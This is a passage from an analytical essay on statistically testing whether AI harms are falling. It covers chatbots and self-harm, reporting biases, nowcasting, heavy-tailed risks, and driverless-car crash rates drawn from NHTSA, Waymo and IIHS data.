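Chatbots may also prevent harm. Aarhus University notes that some patients in the Danish records used chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness. *Technological folie à deux* cites users who reported fewer suicidal thoughts. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) observes that many people with suicidal thoughts struggle to get timely help. That study analysed Reddit posts and surveyed people with serious mental health problems who had used AI for support.

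Testimony that a chatbot helped someone has the same weakness as testimony that one caused harm. The outcome might have happened anyway, since many people in a crisis recover without a chatbot. Both kinds of evidence are also incomplete, because surveys of living users leave out people who died, and searches of news reports leave out people whom a conversation helped to stay alive.

A comparison group can account for both the harm AI causes and the harm it prevents. Suppose researchers randomly give 100,000 lonely adults a companion app for a year, and another 100,000 get nothing. In that year, 480 people in the first group and 500 in the second go to hospital for self-harm. Investigators establish that the app caused 30 of the 480 cases. An incident tracker would record up to 30 harms and no benefits. The trial's best estimate is that the app reduced the total by 20, so it prevented about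 50 cases while causing 30.

Even with a trial this big, the true net figure could be anywhere from about 80 cases prevented to 40 caused, because of chance alone. A favourable total wouldn't excuse the 30 injuries if the company could have prevented them without losing the benefits.

The result also depends on what the second group gets. An app might do better than nothing but worse than a telephone helpline, so a company that compares it with nothing and a health service that compares it with a helpline could run honest trials and reach opposite conclusions. The trend can also change when the alternatives do. If a government closes a helpline, more of the people without the app will come to harm, and the app's net harm will fall even if the app doesn't improve. KFF reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the 988 line's dedicated service for LGBTQI+ callers.

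Comparison groups will become harder to find. Once nearly everyone uses a chatbot, the remaining non-users will be unusual, so comparing them with users will be a poor way to measure the chatbot's effect. Researchers who want to measure net harm in 2030 would benefit from collecting data on non-users now.

### Acting before the cause is known

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks the evidence already justifies regulation. Aarhus University quotes him as saying it is too risky to let companies decide whether their products are safe enough. He compares the situation with social media, which countries have only recently begun to regulate, some 20 years after it reached a global audience. A study large enough to measure an effect on suicide could take years, and people could die in the meantime.

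The best reply is Black and colleagues' history of vaccine scares, which shows that acting on a false signal can also kill people. The false belief that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led British parents to refuse it, and more people fell ill and died of measles. In Nigeria, unfounded fears about polio vaccination stopped campaigns and led to a substantial rise in polio.

Safeguards on chatbots could cause similar harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) questions abruptly ending a conversation when someone mentions suicide. Research on psychotherapy links premature endings to worse outcomes, and research on crisis lines suggests that a sudden disconnection can interrupt someone's recovery. The paper acknowledges that this evidence doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

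The evidence needed to justify a measure should depend on the measure's downsides if the signal turned out to be false. Suppose a restriction would prevent 300 deaths if chatbots are as dangerous as feared, but would cause 100 if they aren't, by cutting people off from support. On those numbers, the restriction is worth introducing if the probability that the fear is justified exceeds 25%. Having doctors ask patients with new psychosis about their chatbot use has almost no downside, so it needs much less evidence than the restriction, while a ban for all adults needs much more.

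Acting early can also produce the missing evidence. If a company adds a safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its users three months before the rest, it creates a comparison group with little extra work. To learn whether the safeguard reduced harm, the company would need to know what happened to people after they closed the app. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose asking patients to donate their transcripts and to let researchers link them to records of hospital admissions, self-harm and changes in medication.

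## Testing whether a fall is real

If the measured rate of harm from AI is lower this year than last year, AI may have become safer. Chance, late reports, a change in reporting, errors in the inputs and the analyst's choices can also produce a fall. Chance is the quickest to check because the test needs only each year's event count and exposure.

### How many events a comparison needs

Divide the second period's rate by the first period's. If *a* events happened in the first period and *b* in the second, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from the ratio divided by a factor to the ratio multiplied by it:

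factor = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With equal exposure, 10 events followed by 5 give a ratio of 0.5, and

factor = exp(1.96 × √(1/10 + 1/5)) ≈ 2.93

The interval is therefore about 0.17 to 1.46, so the data are compatible with anything from an 83% fall to a 46% rise. The range is so wide because small counts vary a lot by chance. If a fair coin is tossed 15 times, the split is 10–5 or more uneven about 30% of the time.

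An analyst can also work out in advance how many events a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of *r* at the usual 5% significance level, with equal exposure, the first period needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)² events

Detecting a halving of the rate takes 7.84 × 3 / 0.48, or 49, events in the first period. Detecting a smaller fall takes far more. If use grows, fewer first-period events are enough, because the second period then supplies more.

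| True fall in the rate | Events needed in the first period, same exposure | If exposure triples |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 49 | 27 |
| A fifth | 354 | 223 |
| A tenth | 1,490 | 970 |

Many counts of AI harm are too small to test whether a fall is real. Abraham and colleagues had only 39 self-driving-car incidents from the four years for which they knew the mileage, so their failure to find a significant decline is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

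The formulas assume that events are independent, but AI harms often aren't. A faulty update can hurt many people in the same week, and a famous victim can prompt many similar stories. In the deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the variance around a simple model was 1.85 times what independent events would produce. With that much clustering, detecting a halving takes about 91 events instead of 49.

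Choosing the starting point after looking at the data can also make a steady harm appear to fall. Suppose a harm averages 10 cases a month and its underlying rate never changes. The worst month of a typical year will have about 15 or 16 cases. A company that adds a safeguard after that month can expect a fall of about a third even if the safeguard does nothing. Comparing the whole year before the safeguard with the year after it mostly avoids this problem.

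Testing many events also makes false discoveries likely. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving-car incidents before and after each of 17 events (crashes, rules and company decisions). If none of these events had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 58%. After correcting for this, they found no significant results.

Their deepfake analysis tested 22 policies and did find significant results, including a fall in risk after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. They take this as evidence that early action by platforms worked. But the database recorded only about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month then, so each three-month window would usually contain one incident or none. The same method found an equally large rise after Facebook launched a competition to detect deepfakes. With so few incidents, neither result is good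 evidence that the policy had an effect.

### When there are no events at all

A ratio can't be tested this way if one period has no events. But by the rule of three, if no events occur in *n* units of exposure, the 95% upper limit for the rate is about 3/*n*, because when the expected number of events is 3, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%.

Suppose a new delivery robot completes a million trips without injuring anyone. Its injury rate could still be as high as 3 per million trips. If the previous model injured 2 people per million trips, the new robot's record doesn't show an improvement. The company would need 1.5 million injury-free trips to show that the new model is safer, and 3 million to show that it has at least halved the rate.

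The rule also assumes the company hears of every injury. If only a tenth of injuries are reported to it, a million trips without a report are compatible with 30 injuries per million trips.

### Reports that have not arrived yet

A recent month can look safe because its reports are still on the way. Nowcasting estimates what the count will be once they arrive. The analyst works out from past delays what fraction of reports usually come in within one month, two months and so on, then divides each recent count by that fraction. Here is an invented example, as it would look at the beginning of December:

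| Month of harm | Reports so far | Share that has usually arrived by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 57 | 95% | 60 |
| September | 48 | 80% | 60 |
| October | 33 | 55% | 60 |
| November | 13 | 20% | 65 |

The raw counts fall by 77% between August and November, while the estimates are almost flat. But the November estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 13 reports. Chance alone gives that number a 95% interval of about 7 to 22, so the final count could be between 35 and 111. If people have begun reporting faster and 30% of reports now arrive in the first month, the estimate drops to 43 and the fall may be real.

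Abraham and colleagues used this method on deepfake incidents. Because 97.7% of incidents since 2021 had entered the database within four months, they corrected only the last four months' counts, multiplying the latest by up to five. That percentage covers only incidents already reported, not, for example, a 2025 scam that first comes to light in a 2028 trial, so the true delays are probably longer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that if delays are longer, their cap on the correction would leave recent counts too low. They also warn that a few low months at the end of a series can lead software to wrongly detect a shift to a safer phase.

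The window matters even more for self-driving cars, where they corrected the last six months. They say six months covers 95% of the delays they observed, but the smooth curve they fitted to the same delays implies that about 18% of reports take longer to arrive.

A simpler method is to leave out the newest data. Mengesha and colleagues wrote software that compares periods in incident databases and skips the latest three months. Analysts can also compare yearly totals at the same point after each year ended, for instance the 2025 total as of March 2026 with the 2024 total as of March 2025. This requires dated copies of the database and works only if the speed of reporting has not changed.

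### Do stable biases cancel?

Suppose a complaints office receives 400 reports of a harm in one year and 280 in the next, with no change in exposure. The ratio is 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.82, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 30% fall. But the interval describes reports rather than harms. If 10% of harms reached the office in the first year, there were 4,000. The number in the second year depends on the reporting share:

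| Reporting share in year two | Harms in year two | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 | −30% |
| 8% | 3,500 | −12.5% |
| 7% | 4,000 | none |
| 6% | 4,667 | +17% |

If the reporting share dropped from 10% to 7%, that would account for the whole fall. A drop to 8% would account for enough of it that the rest could be due to chance. Collecting more reports wouldn't solve this. If reports fell from 40,000 to 28,000, chance would hardly matter, but a drop in the reporting share to 7% would still explain the whole fall.

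Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels because stable biases, such as a constant share of harms being reported, cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption of stability is weak, because the news coverage, laws, public awareness and company policies that determine what gets reported have all been changing along with AI.

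The share of incidents that gets reported can rise just as harm falls, because a dramatic accident can both remove a danger and make reporters look harder for similar ones. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions in California's mandatory reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the next six months, the number of self-driving-car incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. But the rise was well within the range of chance, and the database also covers other companies, whose cars were still on the road, so it may not reflect a change in reporting.

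One sign that a bias has changed is a shift in reporting delays. Before 2019, deepfake incidents often entered the database years after they happened, but since 2021 the median delay has been one day. A process that has sped up that much probably also captures different incidents, so comparing 2018 with 2022 is risky.

Comparing minor and serious injuries can also help show whether a fall is real. Suppose the 400 and 280 reports concerned minor injuries, while hospitals, which record nearly every serious case, counted 200 serious injuries in both years. A safety improvement that reduced all injuries equally would have lowered the hospital count too. Either the product had caused fewer minor injuries or people had reported a smaller share of them, and interviewing a sample of users could show which.

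Another check is to look at a trend AI couldn't have affected. If complaints about late parcels fell by 30% at the same office in the same year, a new web form for filing complaints is a more likely cause than safer AI.

None of these checks can prove that the reporting share stayed constant. A careful report would therefore state how large a change in the share would overturn its result. In the example, the fall remains statistically clear only if the share stayed above about 8.2%. A reader who knows that the office closed its telephone line that year can then judge whether it is plausible that the share stayed above that level.

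### Simulating uncertain inputs

Some trends rest on estimates rather than counts. In the estimate for chatbots and self-harm, exposure tripled between 2024 and 2025 while bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7, but there is no count of independent events to put into the formula for chance. Mengesha and colleagues used a simulation instead:

1. They gave each estimate an uncertainty factor, which was 2 for the two harm figures and 1.5 for the two exposure figures. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and double.
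2. They drew a random value for each of the four quantities from a log-normal distribution. This is a bell curve on a multiplicative scale, so a value is as likely to be half the estimate or less as double or more.
3. They checked whether exposure and the harm rate rose or fell in that draw, and treated changes of less than about 5% as flat.
4. They repeated this many times and counted how often each trajectory came up.
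5. They moved some of the weight to "unclassifiable", depending on how often the draws disagreed about direction.

The result was 58.6% for "mitigating" (more exposure, lower harm rate), 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

The final adjustment makes these numbers easy to misread. Under the paper's formulas, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in 14% and stays flat in 4%. The adjustment subtracts 14 from 82, divides the resulting 68% among the named trajectories and labels the remaining 32% unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore deliberately cautious. For someone who accepts all the inputs, the chance that the rate fell is about 82%.

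That figure still has the flaw mentioned earlier, because the simulation draws harm and exposure independently even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other. Many of the draws therefore pair high exposure with low harm, a combination the original calculation rules out.

If we redo the calculation with the link restored, the rate depends only on the share of bad responses. If exposure explains part of the factor of 2 and that share explains the rest, the share's own factor is about 1.75. The last row of the table uses a factor of 3 instead.

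| Assumption | Draws in which the rate falls | "Mitigating" after the adjustment | "Unclassifiable" after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and exposure independent, as published | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Linked, share of bad responses uncertain by a factor of 1.75 | 91% | 80% | 15% |
| Linked, share of bad responses uncertain by a factor of 3 | 75% | 42% | 46% |

Restoring the link makes the fall look more certain, but allowing slightly more uncertainty in the share of bad responses makes it look less certain than before. The result depends mostly on a factor that somebody has to choose. Mengesha and colleagues describe their factors as rough estimates and say they offer no formal method for setting them. A factor of 3 isn't excessive, since the share of bad responses comes from one company's tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

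### How the analyst's choices can decide the answer

Abraham and colleagues' study of deepfakes shows how much a conclusion can depend on the model. They used an algorithm to divide their adjusted series into segments with different average levels, then used rules to assign each segment a phase based on how high the risk was and whether it was rising. In the main version of the analysis, the plateau that began in March 2022 is a single segment.

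| Version | Segment | Incidents per month | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three segments, original rules | March 2022 – September 2025 | 6.5 | Endemic and mitigated |
| Three segments, simplified rules | March 2022 – September 2025 | 6.5 | Endemic and unmitigated |
| Five segments, original rules | January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | Endemic and unmitigated |
| Five segments, original rules | February – September 2025 | 13.2 | Rare and mitigated |

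In the main text they call the plateau "unmitigated" because no outside intervention has been shown to reduce deepfake risk structurally. That may be a sensible belief, but it isn't a result of the analysis, because the original rules labelled the plateau "mitigated". They disclose the change and say it doesn't affect their main finding, the move from a low level to a high one. But it matters a great deal to a legislator, who would read "mitigated" as a sign that existing measures are working.

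The last row is odder, because the months with the most incidents in the series get the safest label that a harm with recorded incidents can have. Abraham and colleagues based their exposure estimate on GitHub stars, and it had grown enough to produce that label. They say it is an open question whether risk had returned to normal or the exposure estimate had only grown faster than the number of incidents.

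The adjustment for media attention can hide a real fall or rise in harm. It uses Google searches for "deepfake" to remove incidents that came to light only because people were paying attention. In the model, a rise of 24 points on Google's 100-point scale goes with 88% more incidents, although this link was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). But harm from deepfakes also leads people to search for them. Suppose the number of victims fell by 47% and searches dropped by 24 points as a result. The model would predict 47% fewer incidents from the drop in searches alone, so the adjusted figures would show no improvement.

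The model also includes a curve for time, and the "risk" that the algorithm divides into segments is what remains after subtracting the model's prediction. The curve can therefore absorb a steady rise or fall in danger before the algorithm looks for one. The plateau was labelled "mitigated" partly because it sloped slightly downward, but that slope is measured against a curve that was bending upwards.

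Analysts can guard against this by writing down the rules for each label before they see the results, following those rules, and publishing the raw series next to the adjusted one. If dropping one adjustment changes the direction of the trend, as it might here, readers should know that the finding depends on that adjustment.

### When a few disasters carry most of the harm

The checks so far treat every event as roughly equal, but for some harms a few events account for almost the whole total. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot responses that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about harmful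 chatbot characters on several platforms. The trend therefore depends on whether an editor includes entries like these two.

Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines an America where the average height is the same as today but heights follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line would see long runs of tiny ones and could easily conclude that giants no longer existed.

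War deaths have this pattern, and researchers have argued for years about whether the scarcity of large wars since 1945, known as the "long peace", reflects a real decline. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Wars with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously. If such wars strike at random at that rate, the chance of having none in the 70 years after 1945 is

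e^(−70/93) ≈ 47%

So a quiet period that long would not be surprising even if the danger never changed. Any period will look peaceful if the comparison starts with the Second World War. Taleb calls the apparent drop a "natural optical illusion after a large deviation" in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*.

Cirillo and Taleb also show that the average death toll of past wars understates the danger, since a limited record probably doesn't include the worst that could happen. They estimate that the true average for large wars, scaled to today's population, is about twice the recorded average.

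Clauset reached a similar conclusion with 95 wars between states. Large wars (at least 26,625 battle deaths) numbered 19 in the 117 years from 1823 to 1939 and 5 in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. The rate fell by about half, a ratio of 0.48, but the formula for chance gives an interval of about 0.18 to 1.29, which includes 1, or no change. In simulations where the danger of war stayed constant, 62% of the histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the later one. The present pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to become statistically significant.

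In *Fooled by Belligerence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends his book on the decline of violence against an essay by Taleb. He says that the long peace is a fact about the past and that he never predicted it would last. Besides the count of wars, he points out that developed countries have cut conscription and the share of their economies that they spend on armed forces, that conquest of territory has almost disappeared, and that France and Germany no longer plan for war with each other. Scholars noted many of these changes decades ago, so they didn't go looking for them after an unusually long run of luck. Pinker adds that war can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive, in which case the question of whether the world is "safer" has no single answer.

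Other critics dispute the calculation itself. *No peace in our time?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a larger population should produce more wars of any given size, so the long quiet is more remarkable than the raw gaps between wars suggest. In Cirillo and Taleb's figures, scaling death tolls to today's population shortens the average gap between wars with at least 10 million deaths from 133 years to 52, which lowers the chance of 70 quiet years from 59% to 26%. The quiet is then stronger evidence of a change, but still weak. Clauset rejects such scaling because population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) tests the risk of dying in battle rather than the size of wars.

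Some analyses do find a change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) first tested methods for finding when a series shifts, using 1,000 simulated heavy-tailed series with one shift each. Most of the standard methods failed to find exactly one shift. Using a method that did better, they found shifts in the real data around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

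Cirillo and Taleb are right that the count of large wars can't establish a decline, but it can't rule one out either. They concede this when they say the data are neither for nor against a structural change, which is a weaker claim than calling the decline an illusion. Clauset likewise can rule out only a dramatic change. Pinker's evidence about armies, borders and war plans is a better reason to believe in a decline, because it doesn't depend on waiting for another world war.

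The same problem would arise with AI in critical infrastructure. Suppose AI systems running power grids injure 200 people in an ordinary year and have a 2% yearly chance of a failure that injures 100,000. The expected harm is 200 + 2,000 = 2,200 injuries a year, but a decade has an 82% chance of passing without a large failure. Now suppose engineers fix the everyday faults, which cuts ordinary injuries to 100, while the systems become more tightly connected, which raises the yearly chance of a large failure to 4%. Expected harm nearly doubles to 4,100 injuries a year. A decade would still have a two-thirds chance of passing without a large failure, and in that case the official injury count would fall by half.

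For such systems, an analyst should publish the trend in ordinary injuries separately and say that it doesn't cover disasters. Evidence about disasters has to come from more frequent events or from things engineers can inspect directly, such as near misses, failed backups and whether staff can still run the grid by hand.

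## A complete example: driverless cars

Driverless-car crashes have better public data than any other AI harm, so an analyst can take nearly every step described so far. The event is a crash and the exposure is miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues turned this into a monitoring question: how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles driven by autonomous vehicles on US public roads in each calendar year? "Autonomous" here means that the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, so driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise don't count.

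### Which crashes companies must report

The crash counts come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. In 2021 it ordered certain manufacturers and operators, now 106 in total, to report certain crashes. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies must report even unverified allegations, whether from a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper. The penalty for failing to report is up to $27,874 per violation per day.

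For driverless cars, these rules took effect on 16 June 2025:

| Result of the crash | Report due |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month |
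| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the driverless car | Never |

The important change is in the last row. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the previous version of the order required a report in that case too. The amendment also ended a rule that required several companies to report the same crash. NHTSA keeps the reports from before the change in separate archive files.

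NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it set the new limits because reports of minor "fender bender" incidents are less likely to give investigators anything to act on. In the same notice, it rejects collecting mileage. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and says it isn't designed for comparing technologies.

California has required crash reports since 2014, for property damage of any amount. Its yearly mileage reports have no national equivalent.

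### A rate for the whole industry

Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports to NHTSA for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They had to estimate the miles driven from an industry association's running totals, which were 44 million by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Drawing straight lines between these points gives about 57 million miles for 2024.

There was no industry total for the end of 2025, so it was estimated by dividing the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, by its share of the industry. Waymo had driven about 170 million miles by then, which gave a cumulative industry total of about 300 million miles, about 187 million of them driven in 2025.

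| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 (they give 5.4) | × 0.58 |

There were enough crashes that, if the mileage were exact, the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.58 would run only from about 0.52 to 0.64. But Mengesha and colleagues think each mileage figure could be off by a factor of 1.5, and including that error widens the interval to about 0.32 to 1.04. A fall is still much more likely than a rise, but a constant rate is also consistent with the data.

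Waymo's share of the industry is the weakest input. Waymo had 49% of the industry's miles by May 2025 and 68% of the crash reports, and Mengesha and colleagues used the average of the two. Treating a share of crashes as a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which nobody knows. Using 49% alone, the estimate is that the industry drove about 234 million miles in 2025 and the rate fell by 54%, compared with about 137 million miles and a 21% fall using 68%.

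Waymo's mileage alone gives a lower limit on the industry's miles in 2025. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, so it drove about 120 million driverless miles that year. Even if no other company had driven any, the industry's rate would have been 8.5 crashes per million miles, 10% lower than the estimate for 2024.

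### How much the new reporting rule could explain

Mengesha and colleagues assign a 91% probability to "mitigating", meaning more miles driven and a lower crash rate. To calculate this, they assumed that each crash count could be off by a factor of 1.1. That barely covers chance variation and doesn't allow for the change in the reporting rule halfway through 2025, which their example doesn't mention.

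At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports, or 740 more than NHTSA received. The new rule applied only from mid-June. Because the fleet was growing, roughly 60% of the year's miles came after that date, so about 1,060 of the expected reports would have too. The rule could explain the whole fall only if it removed 740 of those 1,060 reports, or 70%.

That seems too many. Waymo says that 43% of its reported crashes with other vehicles or objects through the end of 2025 changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, which usually means dents and scratches. The new rule exempts only those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo and did less than $1,000 of damage. IIHS points out that driverless cars carry expensive sensors, so even a light knock can cost more than that.

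Suppose the rule removed 43% of the later reports anyway. Under the old rule, there would then have been

1,021 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.57) ≈ 1,376 reports

in 2025, or 7.4 per million miles. The fall since 2024 would be 22% instead of 42%, so the new rule could account for about half of it. If Waymo's share of the miles was also 68%, the rate would be 10 per million and there would be no fall at all. The industry's reported crash rate probably did decline in 2025, but these figures don't establish it.

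An analyst could avoid the problem by counting only crashes that companies had to report under both versions of the order, such as those in which an airbag deployed. The mileage would still be uncertain for every company except Waymo.

### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's safety studies answer a different question. They compare its cars with human drivers over the same distance, and a large difference between the two wouldn't show whether the cars are improving. Waymo describes the method on its data page:

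1. Researchers take the crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA and keep those in which a car with no human driver was on the road and something touched it. They leave out legally parked cars, because police data do too.
2. They calculate a human crash rate from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so a plain city average would make Waymo look worse than it is.
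4. They raise the human rate for crashes with injuries, because police never hear of about 32% of them. Dividing by 0.68 makes this correction.

The human and Waymo crash rates must also use the same unit. In 2022, Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's figure counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3. Using the 1.9 would make Waymo's crash rate, relative to that of human drivers, look almost twice as high as it is.

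By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

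These totals include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. The advantage is much smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 against an expected 169.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Excluding San Francisco has about the same effect, leaving a reduction of about 73%. Human drivers' injury crash rate is so high there that the city accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction there is 90%, compared with 65% in Los Angeles.

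Researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a study of 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes than human drivers. These results are close to the latest figures. Waymo's own staff wrote much of this research, so the IIHS study is an important check.

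IIHS began with the reports that all companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed hundreds of redundant records and incidents where the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash happened. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. That left 64 crashes in 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

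The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people report. If they had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes reportable, the reduction would have been 37%. They also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The two studies' results differ more for individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, and in Austin it found 4% more, though the sample there was small.

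### Are Waymo's cars getting safer?

Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile had fallen. The number of crashes normally rises when a fleet drives more miles. It is harder to tell whether the rate is really falling, because Waymo's headline figures combine all its driverless miles since the service began.

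Those figures have hardly changed. The reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers was 82% at the end of 2025, in Waymo (2026) for the period to March, and again in June. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* gives 73% for an earlier total of about 22 million miles. The rise from 73% to 82% may partly reflect new cities or changes in method, which Waymo says it makes from time to time.

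A running total responds slowly to new data, so it is better to look at the newest miles separately. Waymo doesn't publish yearly rates on its page, but subtracting its December 2025 figures from those for June 2026 gives a rate for the six months in between:

| | Miles to end of 2025 | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Miles, January–June 2026 | Injury crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
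| Los Angeles | 37.9 million | 34 | 0.90 | 29.2 million | 24 | 0.82 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 53.5 million | 41 | 0.77 | 28.9 million | 14 | 0.48 |
| Phoenix | 68.6 million | 40 | 0.58 | 23.5 million | 12 | 0.51 |
| Austin | 10.7 million | 7 | 0.65 | 10.3 million | 4 | 0.39 |
| All four | 170.7 million | 122 | 0.71 | 92.0 million | 54 | 0.59 |

The table leaves out Atlanta, which Waymo added to its comparison in 2026. It also assumes that Waymo didn't revise its older crash data between the two updates.

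The rate fell in all four cities, and by 18% overall. Los Angeles, which has the highest rate, grew from 22% to 32% of the miles driven. If the mix of cities had stayed the same, the fall would have been 21%. But 54 crashes are too few to be sure of a change this small. The 95% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from about 0.60 to 1.13, so there may have been no improvement.

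Other outcomes are inconclusive. Crashes with an airbag deployment rose from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles in the same four cities, but this change could also be due to chance. There were no new crashes with serious injuries, but at the earlier rate we would expect fewer than two, and there would be none about 17% of the time. The count may also rise, because Waymo needs police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived.

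The 2025 change in the order could affect even the injury figures. Read literally, the order doesn't require a report if another vehicle hits a driverless car, the damage is below $1,000 and the injured person doesn't go to hospital. Waymo says companies must report every alleged injury, so it may still report such cases. If it had stopped, reported injuries in rear-end crashes should have dropped sharply, but they only went from 0.33 to 0.31 per million miles, so there is little sign that reports are missing.

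The San Francisco data show why the comparison with human drivers is a poor measure of progress. Between the two updates, Waymo's total injury rate there fell by 13%, but its advantage over human drivers grew only from 89.7% to 90.1% because the human benchmark also fell, by 10%. A company's cars could get safer every year without increasing this advantage, and the advantage could grow just because human drivers got worse.

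Waymo says it combines data from different software versions because splitting the miles makes the results less certain. That was a good reason at 20 million miles, but it is weaker now that there are 271 million. Waymo's downloadable files give the date of each crash, so outside researchers could calculate yearly rates if the company also published its miles for each year.

### Objections to the comparison

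The most obvious objection is that Waymo supplies the data. Waymo must report crashes, and NHTSA checks those reports against police reports, news stories and complaints from the public, but Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. IIHS used the same crash reports and mileage, so it checked Waymo's analysis more than its raw data. Still, misreporting could explain the whole difference in injury crashes only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold or hidden about 840 injury crashes. Hiding that many seems implausible, because passengers, other drivers and police officers see what happens.

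A better objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't prove that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober. For similar reasons, it can't compare its cars with taxis or adjust for the time of day.

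Cars also differ in age, and newer ones protect people better. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. The study found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference.

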